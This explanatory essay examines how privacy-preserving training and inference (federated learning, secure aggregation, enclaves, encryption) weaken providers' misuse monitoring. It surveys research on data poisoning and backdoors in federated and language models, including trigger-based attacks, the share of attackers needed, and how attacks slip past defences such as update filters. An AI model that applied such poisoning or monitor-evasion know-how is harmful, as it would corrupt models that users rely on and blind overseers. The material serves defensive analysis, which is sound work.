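# How privacy-preserving AI training and inference limit safety monitoring and misuse detection

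## What do safety monitors look at, and what does each privacy technology hide?

Privacy-preserving machine learning techniques let developers train and run AI models on data they cannot read. Some keep the data on the owner's device, some encrypt it, and others process it inside hardware built to prevent even its operator from reading it. Phone makers and messaging services have begun to consider or adopt these techniques for AI features because what people tell an assistant can be as private as their messages to friends.

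The same techniques take evidence away from the developer. Safety monitoring means examining prompts, responses, training data or accounts to find misuse, attacks or model misbehaviour. At AI companies today, most of it starts with a person or a program reading text. A developer who cannot read the text has to find these problems some other way or will miss them.

Misuse is the use of a sound model for a purpose that the provider forbids, such as a restaurant owner having a chatbot write fifty fake customer reviews. Data poisoning damages the model itself, through harmful training data or harmful model updates. For example, if someone contributes thousands of recipes that all call for cinnamon, a cooking assistant trained on them may put cinnamon in everything. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A translation program might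 work normally until the words "purple umbrella" appear, and then answer in rhyme. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but a backdoor is harder to notice than poisoning that affects every output, because only people who happen to type the trigger see it.

### A request that the provider can read

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a short, polite email reminding a customer about an unpaid invoice, and the provider can read everything on its own servers.

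The model is the first filter. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company trains ChatGPT to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but still discuss violence for factual, historical or educational reasons. The model would have no reason to refuse a request for an invoice reminder.

A safety classifier, which is a model that scores a prompt or response for a kind of harm, also examines the text and can block it or raise a flag. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude, its chatbot model, and several can run at once, each checking for one type of violation. If a classifier flags possible spam, the system can add instructions to the prompt to steer the response, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the response altogether. For images,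 software compares a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each upload with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists much the same tools, plus blocklists and user reports. The invoice email passes all of these checks.

The provider then stores the exchange. Under the consumer rules in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its back-end storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. If automated systems flag a chat as a violation, the company can keep the chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It may therefore still have the scores years after it has deleted the chat.

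When text is stored, monitors can compare interactions. A reviewer who saw only one invoice email would see ordinary bookkeeping, but four hundred in a night, on behalf of unrelated companies and from a dozen new accounts, look like fraud. Anthropic looks for such cases with hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes each interaction, then analyses the summaries together to find accounts whose behaviour is worrying only in aggregate. The company also compares an account's activity with typical usage to find unusual spikes. OpenAI likewise says that, in cases involving violence, a pattern across conversations may be concerning even when a single message seems harmless.

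After an account or conversation is flagged at OpenAI, trained reviewers assess it in context, including the surrounding messages and behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a signal without capturing intent. In OpenAI's child-safety work, expert review happens only when a classifier has raised a flag, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. That review therefore cannot happen if the classifier cannot run or its flag cannot leave the place where it runs.

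The last step in the sequence is a ban or, rarely, a referral to the police. OpenAI disables the account, may close the user's other accounts, and notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Some newer measures are milder. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Reuters, 2026). *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for that figure, so the trend is unknown. A referral can have serious consequences for the user, as in the case of a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

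Bans are far more common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about one reversal for every thirty appeals. The total includes every kind of violation, even use from unsupported regions, so it doesn't measure how many users were dangerous. Appeals are also hard to judge without a record of what the user wrote.

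These steps need different kinds of access. Refusal only requires that the text reach the model. A classifier needs brief access to the text and a way to block the answer or send a flag. Comparison needs earlier text and an account to link it to, review needs a person with a readable copy, and a ban needs an identity and a reason. The later steps need more access, and privacy technologies tend to remove them first.

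### The same for training

A developer who holds all the recipes for the cooking assistant in one place can search them before training and notice that the fish soup contains cinnamon. The developer can also compare contributors, which would expose an account that has sent nine thousand cinnamon recipes even if each recipe looks plausible.

After training, developers test the finished model. Before a release, Anthropic runs safety evaluations that cover clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Models grade the answers, and people check the grading. Tests like these would find the cinnamon, but they would probably miss the rhyming translator, because a tester who does not know the trigger has no reason to type it. When a fault appears after release, the developer tries to find out which examples caused it, who supplied them, and what else came from the same source.

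Tracing training examples to their writers is already imperfect without encryption. If users allow it, Anthropic may keep their chats for training for up to five years in de-identified form, which protects the writers but presumably makes it harder to trace a bad example to its writer. Deleting a chat does not remove it from a model that has already trained on it.

Training and use are also connected. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, a 2025 study by Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues at New York University and Cornell, describes a feedback loop in which data that a provider collects from conversations is used in the next round of training. A provider that can no longer see conversations may also be unable to see part of its future training data.

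### Why anyone wants the provider kept out

The case for hiding text from a provider holds even if the provider is well-intentioned. Knodel and colleagues note that when a messaging platform holds only encrypted text, users' messages stay safe if the platform is breached, a business partner or government asks for data, or an insider wants to look. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2025) recalls in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* that before about 2011, most cloud-connected devices uploaded their data in plaintext, meaning readable form, which exposed it to hackers, civil subpoenas, government warrants and the platforms' own commercial use.

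He gives the example of Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that broke into American telephone networks by compromising the wiretapping systems built for authorised users. A store of conversations flagged by safety monitors, sorted by type of suspected wrongdoing, would be a similarly attractive target.

Legal demands can also expose user data, without a break-in. A US agency can ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days, though that request alone does not oblige the company to disclose anything. Anthropic reports receiving between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives for 2024. That number is small, but Anthropic holds readable text, and a provider that doesn't has much less to hand over.

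The difficulty is greater for lawyers, doctors and others bound by professional secrecy. Even if a provider truthfully promises that its reviewers seldom open a conversation, a lawyer who uses the service has still put a client's confidences where a stranger can read them. Some providers offer business customers zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. This promise covers only storage, so the provider's machines still handle the text in readable form while they answer. A dispute arose in 2026 over how far zero data retention is compatible with misuse review.

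If only people with secrets use a private service, using it becomes suspicious. Knodel and colleagues describe the remedy as a network effect, in which journalists and dissidents are safer when billions of people encrypt their everyday conversations by default. This is an argument against offering strong privacy only to customers who can show a need for it. But encrypting everyone's messages also gives the invoice fraudster the same protection as the bookkeeper, because encryption works the same way whatever a message contains.

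### What each technology hides, and from whom

In federated learning, each device uses its own data to compute a change to a shared model and sends only that change, called an update, to a server. The method uses no encryption key. Only the participant has the data in plaintext, but the server can read each update and knows who sent it. Knodel and colleagues stress that both the updates and the final model still depend on personal data, and that the model may reproduce pieces of what it learned.

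Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets a server learn the sum of all participants' updates but no single update. Participants mask their updates so that the masks cancel out in the total. They hold the secrets used to make the masks, and only the sender has an individual update in plaintext. Robust aggregation, a standard defence against poisoning, combines updates by a rule such as a median that limits the influence of a few bad ones. Secure aggregation hinders this defence because the server cannot compute a median from the sum alone.

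Differential privacy involves no key either. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, reached by adding noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data, and M the noisy procedure. For every set S of possible results, the standard definition requires

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε is the privacy loss the designer accepts. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 per cent. At ε = 0 the data make no difference, which, as Knodel and colleagues observe, amounts to leaving them out of training. A developer who adds the noise during training has the raw data, unless the user's device has already added noise before sending anything, in which case only the user has them.

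Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, and the result is also encrypted. The user holds the key, so the server never has the plaintext. In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues give the simplest case, in which a third party uses the encrypted versions of two numbers to produce the encrypted version of their sum. Running a language model takes an enormous number of such operations. In March 2025, Knodel and colleagues cited an estimate from Zama, a company that works on the technique, that this costs about $5,000 per word for an average-sized model.

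In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. No party holds a key to all the data, and each sees only its own input in plaintext and the agreed result. How much privacy this gives depends on what they agree to compute. An industry's average salary reveals little about any employee, whereas a result that copied everyone's data would protect nothing. A trained model lies somewhere between, since it depends on its training data as much as a model trained without this technique does.

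A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. Text arrives encrypted. Software in the enclave decrypts it with a key held there, runs the model on the plaintext, and encrypts the answer before sending it out. This is practical for large models today, but its protection is weaker than a mathematical guarantee. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, sometimes through side channels such as shared memory caches, and known techniques cannot fully fix some of these vulnerabilities. Knodel and colleagues note that enclaves generally cannot make internet requests or rely on outside sources of state, which complicates any check that compares today's request with last month's.

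Remote attestation, which is used with enclaves, is a signed statement from hardware that identifies the software running inside, so that a user's device can refuse to send text to the wrong program. It hides nothing itself, and it usually depends on trusting some authority, such as the hardware's maker. It also doesn't establish whether the program is a good one, so an enclave can produce a valid attestation with or without a safety classifier.

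### When the other end is a model

In messaging, end-to-end encryption means that the sender's device encrypts a message, the recipient's device decrypts it, and the platform that carries it cannot read it. The two ends are the users' devices, and the platform is a third party.

Chatbots complicate end-to-end encryption because the company in the middle also runs one of the ends. Knodel and colleagues consider a user, Alice, who asks a cloud-based assistant called Hal about the weather. By their definitions, neither Hal nor the platform that offers it is a third party, since Alice addressed her question to them. Perfect encryption between Alice and the company's server would therefore be end-to-end but hide nothing from the company. Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, describe the difficulty as deciding what an "end" is and where it is.

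Providers use "end-to-end encrypted inference" to mean that the provider, as an organisation, cannot read prompts or responses, although deployed chat systems do decrypt them inside an enclave on a server. Knodel and colleagues object to this usage. Encryption depends on hard mathematical problems and correct software, while enclaves depend on sound hardware and an honest supply chain, and they argue that neither guarantee can replace the other. They accept that enclaves are a substantial improvement on processing plaintext in the open. Green similarly calls Apple's enclave system, Private Cloud Compute, a "vastly weaker guarantee than encryption" but still much better than servers that staff can presumably log into.

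The paper makes four recommendations, written for messaging services that add AI features:

- Services should not use end-to-end encrypted content to train models that other people can query, because such a model may give parts of it away.
- Services should process the content on the user's own device where possible. If it must go elsewhere, no third party may see or use it without breaking the encryption, and it may serve only that user's requests.
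- A provider should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation.
- AI features should generally be off until the user turns them on, with consent that is specific and easy to withdraw.

The advice on advertising has a legal basis. Zoom, the video-call company, settled with the US Federal Trade Commission after it emerged that the "end-to-end" encryption it advertised did not protect all calls. In a conference abstract of the same work, Knodel and colleagues describe a larger fear, that encryption will change from a baseline users can assume to a "bonus feature" that services give up for convenience.

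The strict definition of end-to-end encryption protects the text of a message and anything that someone could work out from it, including whether it contains a given word. A safety signal is a short message, such as a category and severity, that reports suspected misuse without the underlying text. Even "Probable fraud, medium" is a fact about the content, so a provider that promises strict end-to-end encryption and then receives that signal has broken its promise, however little it learned. The rule that content may serve only the user's own requests would also usually exclude such signals, since few users request an inspection. It seems to follow that a provider that wants any alerts from private conversations has to offer something less than strict end-to-end encryption, and should tell its users so, though Knodel and colleagues were not writing about misuse detection and do not draw this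 conclusion.

### Which checks survive

When a provider adopts one of these technologies, a monitoring step can be kept, moved, or lost. It is kept if the provider can carry it out much as before. It is moved if it can still happen, but in a different place or using different evidence. It may run inside an enclave, in a joint computation, or on the user's device, where a client-side classifier can check text before encryption or after decryption. It is lost if the technology prevents anyone at the provider from doing it.

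Some entries depend on the set-up. The secure aggregation entries assume that it runs on top of federated learning, and the differential privacy entries assume that the developer adds the noise. The homomorphic encryption entries assume that the data's owners also hold the key to the trained model. The enclave entries assume that the enclave deletes each conversation after answering, as Apple's does. A dash means that the technology applies to training and doesn't affect later use of the model.

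Some of the checks counted as "moved" have only weak substitutes. In federated learning, the data can be inspected only on a device that belongs to the participant under suspicion. A classifier that runs under homomorphic encryption produces a score that only the user can decrypt. Bans count as "moved" throughout because the provider still controls the accounts, but it must base them on payment details, traffic patterns, reports by other people or a safety signal.

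| Monitoring step | Federated learning | Secure aggregation | Differential privacy | Homomorphic encryption | Multi-party computation | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | – | – | – | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Safety classifier | – | – | – | Moved | Moved | Moved |
| Stored log that staff can read | – | – | – | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Comparing content across sessions and accounts | – | – | – | Lost | Lost | Lost |
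| Human review of the text | – | – | – | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Ban or referral to police | – | – | – | Moved | Moved | Moved |
| Inspecting training data | Moved | Moved | Kept | Lost | Moved | Moved |
| Inspecting each contribution | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost | Moved | Moved |
| Testing the finished model | Kept | Kept | Kept | Moved | Kept | Kept |
| Tracing a fault to its source | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost | Lost | Moved |

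## Why can a federated-learning server not see who poisoned the model?

The standard example of federated learning is a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. People's messages are the best material for training it, but few people want to upload them. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google uses federated learning for its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank, a Chinese online bank, for predicting credit risk. The server in such a system doesn't see the training data, so it can look for poisoning only in the updates and the finished model, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates too.

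### One round of training

A Google team introduced the method: McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds. In the usual version, each round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random group of participants and sends them the current model.
2. Each participant's device trains its copy of the model on the data it holds.
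3. The device subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends back the difference, which is the update.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model.

Participants with more data count for more in the average. Let w_t be the model's parameters in round t, Δ_k the update from participant k, and n_k the number of training examples that k holds. In the form given by Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, the new model is

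w_{t+1} = w_t + η × (Σ n_k Δ_k) / (Σ n_k).

The sums run over the participants in that round, and η is a number that sets how far the model moves.

Suppose the model has a single parameter and three participants hold equal amounts of data. Two of them send updates of 2 and 3, and the third sends 40. The average is 15, so with η = 1 the parameter moves by 15, much further than the first two participants alone would have moved it. A server that received these three numbers would at least have a reason to look at the third participant.

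The server doesn't need the three numbers, though. The top and bottom of the fraction are both sums, so a server that knows only the totals can train exactly the same model. Giving it only the totals is also safer for users, because someone who inspects a user's latest update can sometimes work out individual words the user typed (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*).

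### Masks that cancel

In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues designed, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of the two adds it to their update and the other subtracts it. Say that participants 1 and 2 agree on 5, participants 1 and 3 on −4, and participants 2 and 3 on 7, and that the lower-numbered participant always adds. With the same updates as before:

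- Participant 1 sends 2 + 5 − 4 = 3.
- Participant 2 sends 3 − 5 + 7 = 5.
- Participant 3 sends 40 + 4 − 7 = 37.

The server adds 3, 5 and 37 and gets 45. The unmasked updates, 2, 3 and 40, have the same sum because each mask was added once and subtracted once. The server divides by three and moves the parameter by 15, as it would have done without the masks. But it can't tell that one update was extreme. If all three participants had computed an update of 15, and their pairwise masks had been 0, −12 and −10, the server would have received the same 3, 5 and 37.

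With masks this small, 37 still looks suspicious. Real protocols avoid this with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. If the limit is 100 and the masks are 61, 88 and 30, the participants send 51, 72 and 22, and the participant with the extreme update sends the smallest number. The total is 145, which wraps round to 45. When participants choose their masks uniformly at random from the whole range, each message by itself looks like a random number, and Bonawitz and colleagues show that the messages together reveal nothing about the updates except their sum.

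Some additions make this workable on phones. A model has millions of parameters and each needs a mask, so two phones agree on a short seed and use it to generate the same long list of random numbers. Some phones also lose their connection partway through a round, which would leave their partners' masks uncancelled. Each phone therefore splits its secrets among the others beforehand, so that enough of them together can help the server remove the leftover masks. With about a thousand participants and a million parameters, the protocol needs 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates openly. The work grows quickly with the number of participants, because every phone shares a mask with every other phone. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version that reduces this work by having each phone share masks with only a few others, while the server still receives only the sum.

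The protocol guarantees privacy, but Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that it does not check whether an update is sensible. If the total is obviously nonsense, the server can repeat the round with other participants, but a participant who sends, say, double its real values may go unnoticed. They considered cryptographic proofs that each update lies within a permitted range, but at the time a single such proof would have used more resources than the whole protocol. They also left for future work the problem of identifying who sent a bad update. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may have no suitable test data of its own, so it can't count on catching a bad contribution by testing the model afterwards.

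### An unusual update need not be malicious

Turning off secure aggregation would let the server see each client's update again, but it would reduce clients' privacy, and the server would still have trouble telling which updates were malicious.

In the cooking assistant example, an update that pushes the model hard towards cinnamon in meat dishes may come from the poisoner, who wants the assistant to overuse it, or from someone who cooks Moroccan stews, where cinnamon belongs. A developer who could read the recipes would tell the difference at once. The server has only the updates, and the two senders' updates are long lists of numbers that point in a similar direction. If the server discards both, the assistant never learns about Moroccan food.

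Differences of this kind are the reason for using federated learning. McMahan and colleagues assume that no single user's data will be representative of the population, and that some users will have far more data than others. A model trained briefly on one person's phone tends to fit that person too closely and do badly on everyone else's data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) concludes that a server has to accept even updates that come from inaccurate models and differ sharply from the current one. Otherwise it would lose the variety that federated learning is meant to capture. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) found that attempts to filter out attackers also filtered out honest users with diverse data. The users a strict filter excludes are likely to be those the model already serves worst.

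### How many attackers does it take?

How much this matters in practice depends on how many participants an attacker has to control, and researchers have disagreed about that number since 2018.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on an image classifier trained with 100 simulated participants and a next-word predictor trained with about 80,000 participants, each representing one user of the discussion site Reddit. Their attacker controlled the training software on some of the devices, and so could send any update. One attacker selected in one round could make the image classifier label cars with a chosen feature, such as green paint, as birds almost every time, without changing its accuracy on other images. The effect faded as honest participants kept training, but even a fairly weak backdoor in the word predictor lasted more than 20 rounds. With repeated attempts, 8 attackers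 among the 80,000 participants, or 0.01 per cent, were enough to make the predictor finish a chosen sentence with the attacker's word half the time.

An attacker who could corrupt only the data on the devices, not the software, needed many more participants. The paper gives the number as 400 in its introduction but as 2.5 per cent, which would be about 2,000, in its results section. According to the paper, once a server uses secure aggregation, there is "no way to detect that aggregation includes a malicious model", or to find out who sent it.

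Sun and colleagues, at Google and Cornell, tested a more realistic case the following year. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, and their attackers tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. Attackers made up 3.3 per cent of participants in one version, enough for one in every round, and 0.33 per cent in another, enough for one in every ten rounds. The attack's success depended largely on the share of attackers and fell off below 1 per cent. In the systems they consider realistic, with ten million phones or more, 1 per cent is at least 100,000 phones. Limiting the size of each update and adding a little noise weakened the attack further and hardly affected normal accuracy.

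The two experiments also differed in the data that honest participants held. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave only the attacker pictures with the backdoor feature, whereas Sun and colleagues let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples, which help correct the model. Wang and colleagues responded by choosing inputs that hardly anyone has, so that there would be little honest data to correct the model. In their experiments, a classifier mistook Southwest Airlines planes for trucks, and a word predictor finished sentences about Athens with negative words. Attackers needed to control 0.5 to 1 per cent of participants, and the backdoors survived limits on the size of updates, added noise and a well-known filter for suspicious updates. Wang and colleagues concede that such failures would be rare and affect few people, but they worry that the harm would fall on small groups, such as people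 with uncommon handwriting.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then argued that earlier research assumed too many malicious participants. Work on attacks had assumed up to 25 per cent, and work on defences up to 50 per cent. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25 per cent would mean 250 million phones. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1 per cent for an attacker who corrupts data, and 0.01 per cent for one who breaks into the device and controls the update. Anyone who had broken into that many phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords. An insider at an app company might control a larger share, but could probably take over the server too.

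At these maximums, with plain averaging as the only protection, corrupted data lowered a handwriting classifier's accuracy from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent, and direct control of updates lowered it to 73.4 per cent. With simple defences, the loss was below one percentage point in most settings, even when 1 per cent of participants were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is "highly robust in practice".

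That conclusion is too broad for backdoors, because the study measured only attacks that make a model worse in general. Its maximum of 0.01 per cent is exactly the share of attackers with which Bagdasaryan and colleagues got their word predictor to produce the attackers' chosen output half the time. The criticism applies more strongly to Wang and colleagues, whose attackers were at least five times as numerous as the higher of the two limits allows. For systems with millions of phones, the published evidence suggests that a lasting backdoor on common inputs would be hard to plant, and that simple defences help. The evidence is less reassuring for rare inputs, because few honest users' updates would correct the model's behaviour on them.

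### When the participants are organisations

Since 2025, much of the research has moved to fine-tuning language models, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The participants are often organisations, such as hospitals or banks, and there may be only ten of them, so a single malicious participant makes up 10 per cent of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues had dismissed the danger for such small groups, arguing that the members have contracts with each other and professional staff to maintain their software.

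Newer experiments show that attacks work well if someone inside the group is malicious. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports that malicious participants could make the shared model refuse to discuss a chosen topic, such as lawyers or video gamers. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) also finds federated language models highly susceptible to malicious participants. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten participants, up to four of them malicious, fine-tune several models. In one test, the backdoor was meant to make a Llama model answer negatively whenever a trigger appeared. Under plain averaging, it worked 44 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the type of backdoor. Two established defences that screen updates did no better, as the backdoor still worked 49 to 88 per cent of the time under one and 53 to 94 per cent under the other.

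Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the older defences' search for updates that stand apart from the rest. Honest organisations have different data, so their updates are scattered, whereas the malicious participants all pursue the same goal and send updates that closely resemble each other. Unusual similarity is therefore a better warning sign than difference. Chen and colleagues' own defence compares every participant's update with every other's, and it reduced the attack's success rate in that test to zero. It can't run under ordinary secure aggregation, because the server has to read each update to compare them.

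Still, it is hard to imagine a consortium in which four of ten hospitals are secretly malicious, and the old complaint about unrealistic numbers applies here too. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) avoids it by assuming that every participant is honest. The attacker never joins the training, but puts poisoned examples into public or crowd-sourced data that the participants download in good faith. Contracts and well-maintained software do not protect against this, and the attacker does not have to break into anything.

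In one set of experiments, ten honest participants fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models to answer questions. When 10 per cent of the data was poisoned and spread across all ten participants, the backdoor worked more than 90 per cent of the time, and the models stayed about as good at ordinary questions. With 2 per cent poisoned, it still worked more than 70 per cent of the time. The trigger could be a common word such as "Firstly".

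With the poisoning ratio held at 10 per cent, the backdoor worked less than 1 per cent of the time when one participant in ten had poisoned data, and more than 60 per cent of the time when four in ten did. Two of the three defences that Zhao and colleagues tested kept the success rate near zero as long as the affected participants were a minority. All three failed when they were the majority. A filter that removes unusual updates can't help when most updates carry the same backdoor.

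*FedDetox* (2026) describes a related problem, in which participants unknowingly spread toxic content to the shared model. Participants can check their own data, but *ProtegoFed* (2026) points out that one participant's data may not be enough to recognise the poison. For example, an odd phrase that appears in six records at one hospital looks like a coincidence. It would look suspicious to someone who could see the same phrase in six records at each of the other hospitals, but in federated learning no one can see every hospital's records.

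### Two hundred and fifty documents

All these studies measure poison as a share of either participants or data. In October 2025, a result about ordinary centralised training called that measure into question. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to create a backdoor that was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

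In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The result has limits even for centralised training. The backdoors were simple, and further training on clean data slowly weakened one of them. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted this early would survive the safety training that commercial models go through before release.

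Poisoning 250 phones may not be enough to plant a backdoor in a keyboard used by millions. In centralised training, the model learns directly from every poisoned document, whereas in federated learning a poisoned document affects only one device's update, which the server averages with many others. If 250 phones out of ten million held one poisoned document each, and the server picked 1,000 phones per round, a poisoned phone would be picked about once in forty rounds. Its update would be one of a thousand in that round, and an average of thirty-nine rounds of clean training would follow. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a participant who corrupted only data, and was selected once, failed to plant a backdoor.

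The answer is less clear when ten organisations take part in every round. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoning a single participant's data had almost no effect, which suggests that the number of poisoned documents is not the only thing that matters. But their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they varied the share of poisoned data and did not hold the number of poisoned documents fixed while adding clean data.

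Two parts of the result do carry over to federated learning. A tiny share of poisoned data is not reassuring in itself, and a developer should not assume that collecting more clean data will dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues defend publishing their findings partly by arguing that the attacker has to move first, after which the defender can inspect both the dataset and the trained model. But a federated server has only the model to inspect. If 250 documents are enough to do damage in some federated system, its operator cannot search the training data for them.

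### No one to trace it back to

If a user happens to find a backdoor and reports it, a developer with a central dataset can try to trace it to a contributor, remove all of that contributor's data and retrain the model.

A federated server without secure aggregation can do something similar if it has kept every update with its sender's name. But in the original design, McMahan and colleagues wrote that updates should be short-lived, with no reason to store them after use. Since the averaging does not depend on who sent what, they suggested that devices could send their updates through an anonymity network such as Tor. An operator who follows this advice loses the ability to trace updates to their senders, even without secure aggregation.

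With secure aggregation, the server may still know who took part in each round, but it can't separate the combined update into individual contributions. If one of 500 participants in a round sent a bad update, the server can't tell which one. The operator can restore a copy of the model from before that round, if it kept one and can identify the round, but this also discards the updates from the 499 honest participants. The attacker stays in the system and may be selected again. Medians, size limits and proofs can at best reduce the effect of future bad updates, and don't by themselves identify who sent an earlier one.

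Even identifying the participant who sent a poisoned update might not reveal who poisoned the model. In the scenario that Zhao and colleagues describe, the server would trace the update to an honest hospital that had downloaded a poisoned public dataset. The person who poisoned the dataset would never have been on the server's list of participants.

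## Can robust aggregation and cryptographic proofs keep poison out of hidden updates?

Robust aggregation rules, the standard defence against poisoned updates, mostly work by comparing individual updates. Secure aggregation hides those updates from the server, so researchers have tried giving it less revealing information instead: the sums of small groups of updates, proofs about the size of each update, participants' votes on the combined model, or the result of an inspection inside an enclave.

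### Four ways to combine updates

Let n participants send updates Δ_1 to Δ_n, and let Δ_{k,j} be the change that participant k proposes to parameter j. The length of an update, which mathematicians call its norm, is ‖Δ_k‖ = √(Σ_j Δ_{k,j}²). Most work on robust aggregation builds on these rules:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, so the combined change to parameter j is median(Δ_{1,j}, …, Δ_{n,j}).
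- The trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values for each parameter and averages the n − 2b that remain.
- Krum picks a single update, the one closest to its neighbours. If the server expects up to f attackers, update k gets the score Σ ‖Δ_k − Δ_i‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it, and the lowest score wins.
- Norm clipping shrinks every update longer than a limit B and then averages as usual, so Δ_k becomes Δ_k × min(1, B/‖Δ_k‖).

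With the updates 2, 3 and 40 from the earlier example, the mean is 15, while the median and the trimmed mean with b = 1 are both 3. Clipping with a limit of 5 turns the 40 into a 5, so the mean is about 3.3. Krum needs at least five participants to withstand one attacker, so suppose two more honest participants send 4 and 6. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. Krum picks 3, which has the lowest score, 2, while the update 40 has a score of 2,452.

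A server that has only the total, 45, can't find the median. Three updates of 15 have the same total, but their median is 15. The trimmed mean and Krum can't be computed from the total either. Clipping is more promising because each participant can clip its own update before masking it, but an attacker won't do so unless the server can check.

Robust aggregation rules can shut out unusual but honest participants even when the server can read every update. If one cook makes Moroccan stews and wants to raise the cinnamon parameter, but nine others leave it alone, the median change is zero. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) tested a severe case with 20 participants, nine of them malicious, whose training images came mostly from different classes. The median stopped the backdoor but left the model no better than a naive classifier, while Krum failed to stop the backdoor.

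### Small groups

One compromise is to show the server the sum of each small group's updates. A group of one would expose its member's update, and a single group of everyone would leave the server with only the overall total to check for poison, so the designer has to choose a size in between.

*SAFELearning* proposes a protocol that randomly assigns participants to groups without letting the participants or the server find out who is in which group. If attackers knew their groups, they could adjust their updates to make all the groups look alike. The server receives only the leading digits of the sum of each group's updates. According to the paper's analysis, these digits are few enough to leak no more than the finished model does. The server then measures how far each group is from the current model and discards the most distant groups until the spread looks normal.

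In the test, 1,000 simulated participants in 27 groups of about 37 trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When attackers acted near the end of training, the server in most settings detected them in every affected round without flagging any honest groups. The protocol takes less computation than the original masking scheme because participants exchange secrets only within their own group.

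When the server discards a group, it also loses the updates of the honest members, perhaps 36 people for one attacker. If there are more attackers than groups, most groups are likely to contain one, and training stalls because the server discards nearly every update. *SAFELearning* also assumes that attackers must enlarge their updates to succeed, which is true of many backdoors but, as later experiments showed, not all.

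### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden number meets some condition without revealing anything else about the number. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, used such proofs to enforce a limit on the size of updates that the server can't read. Their system works as follows:

1. The server announces a limit B.
2. Each participant clips its update and sends a commitment to every number in it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that it hides the number but stops the sender from changing it later.
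3. The participant adds a proof that the squares of the hidden numbers sum to less than B².
4. The server checks the proofs, adds up the commitments without opening them, and recovers only the total.

The participant must also prove that each number in the update is small, because secure aggregation uses arithmetic that wraps around. If numbers wrap around at 100, the square of 50 is 2,500, which becomes 0, so an update of 50 would appear to have zero length.

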